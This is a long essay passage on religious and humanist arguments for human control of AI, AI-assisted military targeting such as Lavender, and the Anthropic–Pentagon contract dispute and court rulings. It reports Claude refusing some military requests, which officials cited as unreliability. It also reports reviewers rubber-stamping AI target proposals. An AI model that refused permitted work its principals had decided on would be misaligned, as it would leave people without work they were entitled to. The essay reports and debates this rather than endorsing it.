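Rabbi David Rosen, a co-president of the coalition Religions for Peace, complains in its *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026) that people make less and less effort to gather information and decide responsibly, and prefer sources that confirm their prejudices. The Talmudic rules assume a sender who can recognise a flame when she hands it over. If years of relying on software have weakened her judgement, she may still be liable, but holding her liable will do less to protect others.

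### Buddhism without a separate controller

In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, argues from Buddhist premises that AI should help reduce the suffering of all sentient beings. He considers technical and ethical quality together, and his ideal, which he calls "machine enlightenment", is a system that excels in both. He writes as an individual philosopher, and Buddhists of other schools may well disagree with him.

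Under Hongladarom's standard, which aims to reduce suffering, human control is valuable mainly as a means to that end. A benefits office should keep a clerk if she spares claimants from wrongful refusals, but it would have little reason to keep her if she only made them wait longer. The standard also covers animals such as hens in an automated poultry shed, which the intergovernmental charters largely overlook.

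Buddhist philosophy also raises a more basic difficulty for the idea of control. Demands for human control often imply a person who stands apart from the machine and directs it. Most Buddhist schools deny that anyone has a separate, lasting self. They describe a person as a changing series of physical and mental events, each depending on others. In an early discourse, the Buddha argues that the body, feelings and thoughts are not the self because nobody can simply order them to be a certain way.

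On this view, what the clerk does depends on her quota, her screen, her fatigue and her manager's expectations, so telling her to take control will do little unless those change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reached a similar practical conclusion without Buddhist premises when they applied their conditions to the whole system.

A critic may ask how anyone can be responsible if there is no lasting self. *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient Buddhist dialogue, contains a reply. A man eats a meal in his attic by the light of a lamp. The lamp sets fire to the thatch, and the village burns down. He tells the villagers that the flame he ate by was not the flame that destroyed their houses. The king agrees that this is no excuse, because the second flame came from the first.

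The story also gives a reason to reject the excuse that a learning machine has changed since its maker released it. However, responsibility in the story is based on causes, and the story has only one man with a lamp. An AI system has many causes, and the engineer, the buyer, the manager and the clerk all contributed to the refusal.

In his earlier *A Buddhist Theory of Privacy* (2016), Hongladarom argues that people exist in the everyday sense, even if not ultimately, and that this is enough to justify protecting their privacy. The same argument seems to reconcile responsibility with the denial of a lasting self. To prevent more harm, a court can treat the manager as a person who made a decision, without settling whether she has a self.

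### Signing the same principles

Leaders from several of these traditions have signed the Rome Call, the Vatican-backed pledge of 2020. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's council, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed it at the Vatican in January 2023. In July 2024 representatives of 11 religions met in Hiroshima and supported its six principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Abu Dhabi forum, Religions for Peace Japan and the Chief Rabbinate's commission for interfaith relations.

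Religions for Peace's *Forging Paths for Shared Sacred Flourishing* (2026) summarises the principle of responsibility as "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". Every tradition discussed here could accept this in ordinary cases. An evangelical would think of God's judgement, a Muslim of the trust, a rabbi of the courtyard's owner and Hongladarom of the need to prevent more suffering.

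Such an agreement is not dishonest. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the 1940s, reported that people of opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The list was useful despite their disagreement, and a shared principle can likewise support a demand that the benefits office name a responsible official, whatever the claimants or the official believe about God.

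These different reasons matter more in unusual cases that the statements don't address, because people use them to decide how to extend a principle. If an AI system could suffer, Hongladarom's standard would include its suffering directly. The evangelical signers refuse to assign technology human worth or dignity, so they would need some other reason to protect it, such as the one many Christians give for kindness to animals. If a machine could really choose, the person who sent it might not be responsible under Rav Sama's explanation, but she still would be under the evangelical statement.

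The shared wording resolves few disagreements, even about existing weapons. The commander who launches the munition and accepts the blame has taken responsibility for what it does, which satisfies the Hiroshima principle as summarised, but Pillay would object that nobody could interrupt the attack. Two years after the Hiroshima principle appeared, Religions for Peace was still asking participants in Mauritius what "meaningful human control" means, and still listed a unified ethical position on AI weapons among its objectives.

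Religious groups also worry about different things. The Latter-day Saints' handbook warns that AI cannot replace divine inspiration, the Fiqh Academy forbids insults to religion, and the WCC worries about corporate monopolies. Just after taking part in a new attempt to find common principles, Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis told The Indian Express that "religious communities see priorities differently".

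### The Faith-AI Covenant and its critics

That attempt, the Faith-AI Covenant, differs from the Hiroshima meeting because its organisers want AI companies to follow rules that religious communities help to write. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities held the first roundtable in New York on 30 April 2026. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint groups, among others. The organisers planned further meetings in cities including Nairobi and Bengaluru, and then a summit in Abu Dhabi. A steering group would then oversee a plan to establish the covenant and monitor at least part of it, according to *Plans for Global Roundtables Focus on Moral Boundaries of AI, Developing Covenant* (2026).

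Some critics suspect that companies attend such meetings to improve their reputations. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, called the efforts a distraction at best. She thinks companies once hoped to find universal ethical principles, discovered there were none, and now look to religion for help with ambiguous cases. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' interest but also "an earnest questioning" by some of their staff.

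Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and British minister who is a partner in the initiative, replies that regulation cannot keep up with AI. Religious leaders have experience in guiding people's moral lives, and she believes that most people building AI want to do it well. Dana Humaid, who heads the alliance, describes the New York meeting as a first step towards a credible space for dialogue (IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* (2026)).

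Both sides could be right about motives, because a company can want both good publicity and good advice. Companies' later conduct is better evidence, and so far it is mixed. Microsoft signed the Rome Call in 2020, yet the appeal that the WCC joined in 2026 names it among the companies whose services may have aided Israel's military campaign in Gaza. Even if its services did, Microsoft may not have broken the pledge, since the Rome Call's six principles do not mention military customers.

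Religions for Peace cites Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans as a case in which ethics seemed to prevail over profit. The WCC's fellow signatories point to an NBC investigation which found that Anthropic's Claude model helped support US and Israeli attacks on Iran. Both could be true, because a company can refuse to supply fully autonomous weapons and still sell software that helps people plan strikes. Anthropic's refusal also came before the New York roundtable, so it cannot be credited to the Covenant.

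The Covenant would be harder to dismiss if it included a promise that a company could be caught breaking. For example, a company could promise to publish how often users of a targeting tool reject its recommendations, which the steering group could then monitor. A promise to respect human dignity would not be enough, because it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that participants in these conversations assume companies will build the systems and discuss only how to make the results good. Better promises would not answer that objection. Religious bodies can also ask whether the systems should be built at all. Less than seven weeks after the New York roundtable, the WCC joined the appeal for companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law.

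## Secular humanist declarations

Most of the religious statements trace human authority over machines to God, who made people in his image or entrusted the world to them. Secular humanists need another source for it. The movement's basic statement, Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), describes morality as "needing no source outside of humanity", as reproduced in Secular Connexion's *Secular Humanist Principles*.

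Three declarations from 2019 to 2026 demand human control of AI without relying on a religious premise. Only one comes from organised humanism. Academics, many of them computer scientists, wrote another, and a coalition that includes Christian leaders wrote the third.

### Who wrote them

More than 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society attended a workshop in Vienna in April 2019, according to the *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* by TU Wien, the city's technical university. The next month, 32 authors led by Hannes Werthner of TU Wien issued the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*. They accepted a share of responsibility for the problems they described, such as online monopolies and surveillance. They used "humanism" to mean an intellectual tradition rather than unbelief, so religious people could also sign the manifesto. TU Wien counts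 more than 1,000 signatories.

Humanists International represents humanist and secular organisations in over 60 countries. Its general assembly adopted its *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) on 6 July. Humanists UK, the British member organisation, drafted the text, consulted AI experts and took amendments from other members, according to its *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). Such declarations are binding policy within the movement but do not bind any developer or government.

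The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March 2026. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), a coalition wrote it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. A press report excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) dates the gathering of about 90 people to early January, but the Future of Life Institute's own copy gives 26–28 January, which is probably right. The declaration has 33 principles, although the AFP report in TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* gives the number as 34.

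Religious and secular groups signed it together. Its supporters at launch included the Congress of Christian Leaders, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, a teachers' union, an actors' union, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who agree on little else in politics, also endorsed it. By November 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations, though some names were repeated.

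The January copy commits signatories only to the "spirit" of the list, so a signature is weak evidence that someone accepts any particular principle. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, also used the word "spirit". It added its own statement calling work essential to human dignity and rejecting the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

| | Vienna (2019) | Luxembourg (2025) | Pro-Human (2026) |
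|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should | Recognise that no technology is neutral, and change platforms to protect privacy and free expression | Design systems to be transparent, and support long-term safety research | Build off-switches, be honest about what systems can do, and test chatbots for harm before release |
| Governments should | Regulate for accuracy, fairness and accountability, and act against monopolies | Give citizens the means to question and contest how others use technology | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
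| Who decides | Humans, if a decision could affect human rights | Humans "always", if a decision deeply affects people's lives | Humans choose "how and whether to delegate" |
| Main grounds | Human rights and accountability | Reason, responsibility and shared humanity | Dignity, liberty and democratic support |

### "Always" or by choice

The Luxembourg declaration does not rank its first and third principles, which may conflict. Suppose a parliament votes to let software refuse housing claims without a clerk. This breaches the first principle, under which AI must never displace human judgement and "Decisions that deeply affect people's lives must always remain in human hands." But under the third principle, technology should be subject to democratic control, which the vote seems to provide.

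The Pro-Human coalition can accept the vote more easily, since voting is one way for people to choose whether to delegate. But it also wants people to have the "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI systems. If the office keeps its clerk, she has the authority but not the capacity. Her four-second click also violates the Luxembourg principle, since she hardly uses her judgement. The office has a better defence under the Vienna text, which allows automated systems to support human decisions. It could claim that its software merely supports the clerk's decisions.

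The word "always" is hard to apply literally. Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, can determine whether a pedestrian lives. Humanists presumably do not want the driver to have to approve the braking first. They could reply that engineers made the real decision when they designed the system, but the benefits office could defend its software the same way. The time available is a better basis for distinguishing the two cases, because a car may have to brake within a second, while someone at the office has time to read the file.

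Liam Whitton, who had introduced the Luxembourg Declaration to the assembly, applied its first principle to European law in a speech at the European Parliament, published as Humanists International's *Regulating AI for public health and well-being* (2026). He objected to postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those used to diagnose patients and decide whom to treat first. He feared that hospitals would get used to working without the required oversight, and that the rules might never apply to systems already in use. The first fear is reasonable, but even without a delay the Act would not have secured his principle, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system but still allows the system to decide.

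In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones cited a "convergence of values" between liberal humanism and the Anglican and Catholic churches to argue for regulation, according to Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026). The government replied that it was taking a context-based approach. The convergence concerns what governments should do, and humanists still need their own reason for keeping people in charge.

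### The argument from autonomy

None of the three declarations contains a complete argument, but humanist writings supply the materials for one. A definition quoted by Understanding Humanism treats reason and autonomy as foundations of human existence. In RE:Online's *Humanist In depth* (2026), a humanist's ultimate moral authority is her own conscience. The 2022 declaration adds a right to the greatest freedom compatible with the rights of others. The argument might go as follows:

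1. People can reason about how to live, and act on their conclusions.
2. This ability entitles each person to govern her own life, as far as the same right for others allows.
3. Some decisions about her life have to be collective, such as who receives housing support. She still shares in governing herself if she has a say in the rules, and if those who apply them reason about her case and answer her objections.
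4. If a machine decides, nobody has reasoned about her case.
5. Therefore, decisions that deeply affect people must stay with people.

The argument does not assume that people decide well. Someone who loses her savings in a foolish business was still entitled to start it.

This argument for human control has a weakness, because it bases the right to decide on the ability to reason. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism conceded in 2019 that machines already surpassed people at many tasks in speed, precision and "even analytic deduction". If a benefits office buys software that reads every document, applies the rules consistently and gives the claimant a clear explanation, the software seems to have reasoned about her case more than a clerk would have. By this argument, the software would then have a stronger claim to decide the case than the clerk.

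Joseph Raz's theory of authority makes this objection harder to dismiss. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. A walker following a mountain guide is a simple example. If the software applies housing law more accurately than the clerk, she seems to have the same reason to follow it. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. But this exception does not cover the clerk, because she is deciding about someone else's life.

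Humanists could treat the ability to reason as a threshold, so that the software's greater skill would not give it a stronger claim than the clerk's. Adults, for example, have one vote each, although some reason much better than others. But a machine that passed the threshold would have an equal claim, and no humanist declaration provides for machines to vote.

They could also distinguish means from ends. In a passage quoted in Humanist Perspectives' *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, the 2022 declaration assigns the means to science but adds that "human values must define the ends". The Vienna authors could draw a similar distinction from the Vienna Circle, the philosophers and scientists of the 1920s and 1930s whose rational outlook they invoke. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member, denied that science could establish values. On this view, excellent reasoning may show a government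 how to house the most people for its money, but not whether it should spend the money on housing. This is a good reason for parliament to set the aims of housing policy, but a weak reason to keep the clerk, who only applies them.

### Consent and answerability

A better humanist reply is that skill does not confer authority. A surgeon may know far better than her patient whether an operation would help him, but she is not allowed to operate if he is competent and refuses. An economist who could write a better budget than the finance minister has no right to impose it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagined asking such an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

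According to this reply, authority over other people requires their consent, usually given through elections and laws, and must belong to someone who can answer for its use. An official must give reasons, and she can lose her job or face a court if she abuses her position. Software can also produce reasons, but switching it off is not known to harm it, and it cannot make amends. The argument therefore applies whether or not the software makes better decisions than the official.

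Each declaration gives part of this reply. The Vienna declaration requires decision makers to be responsible and accountable, and the Luxembourg humanists say that AI must never displace "human responsibility for our actions". The Pro-Human coalition wants major changes in AI's role to have democratic support, and would not let companies use AI to escape liability.

The humanist reply resembles the evangelical argument from stewardship, because both treat authority as a role that someone confers. Evangelicals hold that God confers it and people cannot give it away, whereas humanists hold that it comes from other people, who may decide to give it to something else.

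### What the reply leaves unanswered

If authority rests on consent, it is hard to see why voters may not consent to a machine's authority. Defenders of the word "always" in the Luxembourg Declaration could cite John Stuart Mill, who denied that freedom includes the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. Mill's argument supports a narrower rule, against delegation that people could not reverse, because a slave cannot take back the sale, whereas a parliament can repeal a law that lets software decide housing claims. The Pro-Human coalition has such a rule, since it opposes AI development that would irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future.

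In practice, the claimant has also consented to very little. She never agreed to have this clerk judge her, and she may have voted against the government that wrote the rules. If an election still gives the clerk enough authority, an election could presumably give the software enough too.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 1,004 likely American voters, who chose between opposing statements. In the published results, 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Neither statement suited someone who wanted humans in charge but light regulation. Even a perfectly worded poll would measure support for a general principle, not consent to a particular benefits system.

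Answerability does not require a human decision in each case either. As with stewardship, the director of the benefits office could let software decide cases and still answer for every refusal herself, as long as she understood the software well enough for it to be fair to blame her. The reply is therefore a strong argument for keeping people in command, but a weaker one for keeping a person in the loop.

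Keeping a person in the loop may also do harm that should trouble humanists in particular. If the software wrongly refused fewer valid claims than careful clerks did, insisting on the clerks would deny some households the support they are owed. The tenth Luxembourg principle states that AI's ultimate value lies in its contribution to human happiness, which seems to favour the software. A humanist could answer that people also care about having a fellow human judge them. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the office could check by asking claimants.

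Finally, the reply depends on machines being unable to answer for what they do. If a future system could understand an accusation, regret a mistake and suffer a penalty, people could in principle elect it to an office and hold it to account. The Pro-Human coalition wants to avoid this situation, so it opposes legal personhood for AI systems and adds that nobody should design them "such that they deserve personhood". This implies that a machine could deserve it, which Leo XIV would not accept. But the declaration does not explain what people would owe such a machine if someone built one anyway.

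## Human approval of targets proposed by AI

Humanists International wants humans to keep making the decisions that deeply affect people's lives, and armed forces that use AI to find targets usually say that humans still make their decisions. Software proposes a target, and an officer approves or rejects it before anyone fires. Such software is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, so the Geneva text mostly does not cover it, especially since negotiators removed a provision on human review of targets identified by AI. How much control the officer has depends on what she can find out before she approves a target.

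### Lavender

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published the report, which relied on anonymous sources, in April 2024.

Early in the war, according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and were not required to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source described the human staff as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The sources also said, Ynetnews reports, that the army approved Lavender for extensive use after a random sample suggested it was right 90% of the time.

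An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could clear 180 names in an hour. If one name in ten was wrong, about 18 of them would not have been militants. Checking that the target was male would catch a mistake only when the software had marked a woman or a girl. It would not catch a male schoolteacher who shared a militant's name. Belonging to an armed group or taking a direct part in the fighting makes a man a lawful target. The check tested for neither, so it did little to help the system meet the tracking condition.

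On this account, the most important human decision came earlier, when someone judged 90% accuracy to be good enough. That figure was only as reliable as the unit's method of deciding who really was a militant. An investigator seeking the person responsible for the schoolteacher's death would have better reason to start with whoever accepted the error rate than with the officer who had 20 seconds to decide.

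The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the account in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one.

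Much of the army's account could be true even if +972's sources were honest, because a directive states what analysts must do and the sources described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and finds that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, but that the accounts conflict over whether software predicted who was a militant. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems, but that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

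The Amsterdam court faced a similar conflict over Uber's reviewers in Kraków, and decided it by asking the company for evidence of what the reviewers had done. An army could publish how long its officers typically spent reviewing a proposed target and what share of targets they rejected. Those two figures would reveal little about its intelligence methods, which it may have good reasons to keep secret.

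### Nearly 1,000 targets in a day

According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that the US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Fakti.bg makes the stronger claim that the military used the AI to "detect and destroy" the targets. The weaker claim is safer to rely on because finding a target and striking it are separate steps.

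One thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. This is the average interval between targets, so it is not comparable to Lavender's 20 seconds, which is one source's estimate of how long a review took. A single reviewer could spend at most 86 seconds on each target on average. With fifty reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could receive 72 minutes of one person's time, or 18 minutes from each of four people.

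The number of reviewers would not show whether a review was adequate either, because some targets need more checking than others. A short final check might be enough for an air base that planners had studied for years, if they used the software only to confirm its position. A house where someone had reported seeing a commander that morning would need much more. It would also help to know how many of the software's proposals the reviewers rejected.

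The American military confirmed that it had used advanced AI tools in the conflict but said that humans make the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). A Pentagon official later told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (relayed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Even if this is accurate, it doesn't settle whether human control is effective, because the benefits clerk is always in the loop too. Leo XIV's demand that control be effective and self-aware concerns what the person in the loop knows and can change.

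One American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. A reviewer must be able to catch such a mistake, and for that she would need recent information about the particular building. An accurate description of the base next door would not help her. Planners working from an old map could make the same mistake, so the deaths are not in themselves evidence against AI.

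### From approving to monitoring

The Pentagon may not keep a person in the loop for every strike. In April 2026 it approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which it has not published but which Bloomberg has reviewed. According to NDTV, the document describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

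The change would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so an attack could go ahead even if the officer was too busy to look at the target. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them. On the day Bloomberg reported this, the Pentagon's chief AI officer promised that a new network of AI agents would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the promise was about a system the Pentagon was about to field.

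### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva drafts do, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

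The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it gives "appropriate" no fixed meaning. Like "context-appropriate" in the Geneva drafts, the word lets the amount of control vary with the situation. The department can also interpret the standard itself, and it judges its own compliance.

The directive is also a poor fit for AI-assisted targeting. It governs weapons, so a headquarters chatbot that proposes targets for ordinary bombs probably falls outside it, unless lawyers count the chatbot as part of the weapon. If it does fall outside, the rules on human judgement would come mainly from targeting doctrine and the law of war. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions without replacing them.

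In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver (2026), *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon had not released a revised directive by the end of that month, and apparently still had not by early December, so it is too soon to tell whether the revised policy will keep "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command two months after Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, proposed it (Vincent (2026), *Internal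 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier AI developer to deploy its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

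Neither restriction prevents an analyst from asking Claude to propose targets for a person to approve. The second restriction requires little of that person, because a weapon would not be fully autonomous even if an officer approved each proposal after 20 seconds.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

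The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on human control than their dispute suggests. The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and Anthropic wanted a contract that prohibited using Claude that way. They disagreed about who could change this rule. Anthropic's terms would have required the Pentagon to get the company's consent before letting Claude choose targets by itself, whereas Hegseth's would have required only a lawful way of doing so.

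### The case for the government

Democracies entrust decisions about force to officials who answer to voters, legislators and courts, and nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier can write its own view of acceptable warfare into a contract, its executives decide what soldiers may do with a tool they depend on, even when Congress has allowed the use. People who like Anthropic's restrictions might object to another supplier's, which could forbid the use of its software to defend an ally that most citizens want to defend. David Estlund asks what makes an expert boss, and a company would find that question just as hard to answer.

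The government also worried about reliability, because a commander who has planned an operation around software needs to know that it will work. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic and the department later disagreed over a sensitive operation abroad, which made officials doubt the software further. Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor that becomes essential to a mission and then reserves control over lawful uses.

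### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic can reply that it never claimed authority over the armed forces. It declined to supply its product for two purposes, and the department remained free to buy another. Among other reasons, it argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. A developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. Under the tracing condition, someone who understands a system's limits must also accept responsibility for its effects. A company that sold a model for a use it believed unsafe would be ignoring the knowledge that makes it responsible.

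Limiting use to what is "lawful" is also a weak restriction where the law has not settled how much human control a strike requires. The Geneva talks have produced no binding rule. Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite, and it is now doing so. A supplier that agreed to all lawful uses in February 2026 would have agreed in advance to whatever the department later decided it could lawfully do. If the contract contained specific restrictions, the department would at least need the supplier's agreement to change them.

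The government seems right that elected institutions should have the last word on how an army fights, but that does not mean every company must help. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions does not decide whether the state has a death penalty. The comparison is weaker if the state cannot find another doctor, or if this one leaves in the middle of an operation. The government's argument therefore depends on how hard Claude was to replace. If it was easy, the restrictions took little away from the public's power to decide, and if it was very hard, the department had let itself depend on a supplier whose limits it knew.

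### The designation and the courts

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Besides ending the contract, the department ordered Claude's removal from military systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. It pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to do so (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

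The courts reached different results. The first was a federal district court in California, and the second was the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
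| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but also "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In Washington, Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He considered the company's lack of harmful intent irrelevant because, in his view, the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority still found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in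 theory send updates.

Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and would have limited it to subversive or deceptive conduct. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review gives a more ordinary example, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The majority's reading seems very broad, because most modern software comes from a company that trained or programmed it to refuse something.

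The majority also held that the Secretary could reasonably end all use of Claude at once rather than slowly review each use. But the government's best argument, that elected officials should decide how the army fights, only partly supports this choice. Ending the contract would have been enough to free the department from Anthropic's terms. To justify barring contractors from using Claude, the government must also argue that software with such limits is dangerous anywhere in the military's work, even in a contractor's tool for checking spare parts.

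Neither court decided how much human control a strike requires, or whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. The Washington majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. In effect, it left the standard of control to the department, subject to any limits Congress sets.

### The theologians' brief

Catholic theologians and ethicists filed briefs supporting Anthropic in March and April, and after the September ruling a group of them supported its request for a rehearing. The group includes Jana Bennett of the University of Dayton, the bioethicist Father Michael Baggot and the philosopher Joe Vukov, according to Payne's *Catholic Moral Theologians Urge Federal Court To Support ‘Clear Boundaries’*. They argued that mass surveillance violates human dignity, although privacy is not an absolute right. They also argued that autonomous weapons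 "obscure human agency", move responsibility from people to machines, and may speed up military decisions until human involvement becomes impossible. They concluded that Anthropic had acted as a responsible corporate citizen, not as a threat to the supply chain.

The theologians' argument about speed, which defends Anthropic's second restriction, also applies to software that proposes targets for human approval. Such software speeds up decisions too, and if +972's sources are right, it left officers in Gaza with hardly any time to exercise practical judgement. Anyone who accepts the theologians' argument should therefore want limits on AI-assisted targeting that the restriction did not contain.

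The brief also makes a stronger case for what the standard should be than for who should set it. Leo XIV's doubt about letting a few people choose an AI system's values applies to a company's executives too. The theologians could answer that Anthropic was refusing to cooperate in something it thought wrong, which Catholic moral teaching permits and sometimes requires even when the law allows the act. That is a good defence of the refusal, but it would not justify a company governing how an army uses AI more generally.

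### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

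If Anthropic wins, contractors could use Claude in military work again, but the department could still refuse to buy from any company that does not accept all lawful uses. Only Congress or a treaty could set a binding minimum for what an officer must know before approving a target.

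## Evidence on whether human overseers catch errors

Congress could require officers to know a lot before they approve a target, but this would prevent mistakes only if well-informed officers noticed them. Rules for benefits offices, banks and hospitals depend on the same assumption. Researchers have tested it on recruiters, doctors, child-welfare workers and programmers, often by showing them wrong outputs and counting how many they rejected. In most of these studies, people missed a large share of the errors. They did better in a few settings, most clearly when they had information that the software lacked.

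An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. An overseer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless, so it matters which of these failures each experiment counted.

### Recruiters and bankers

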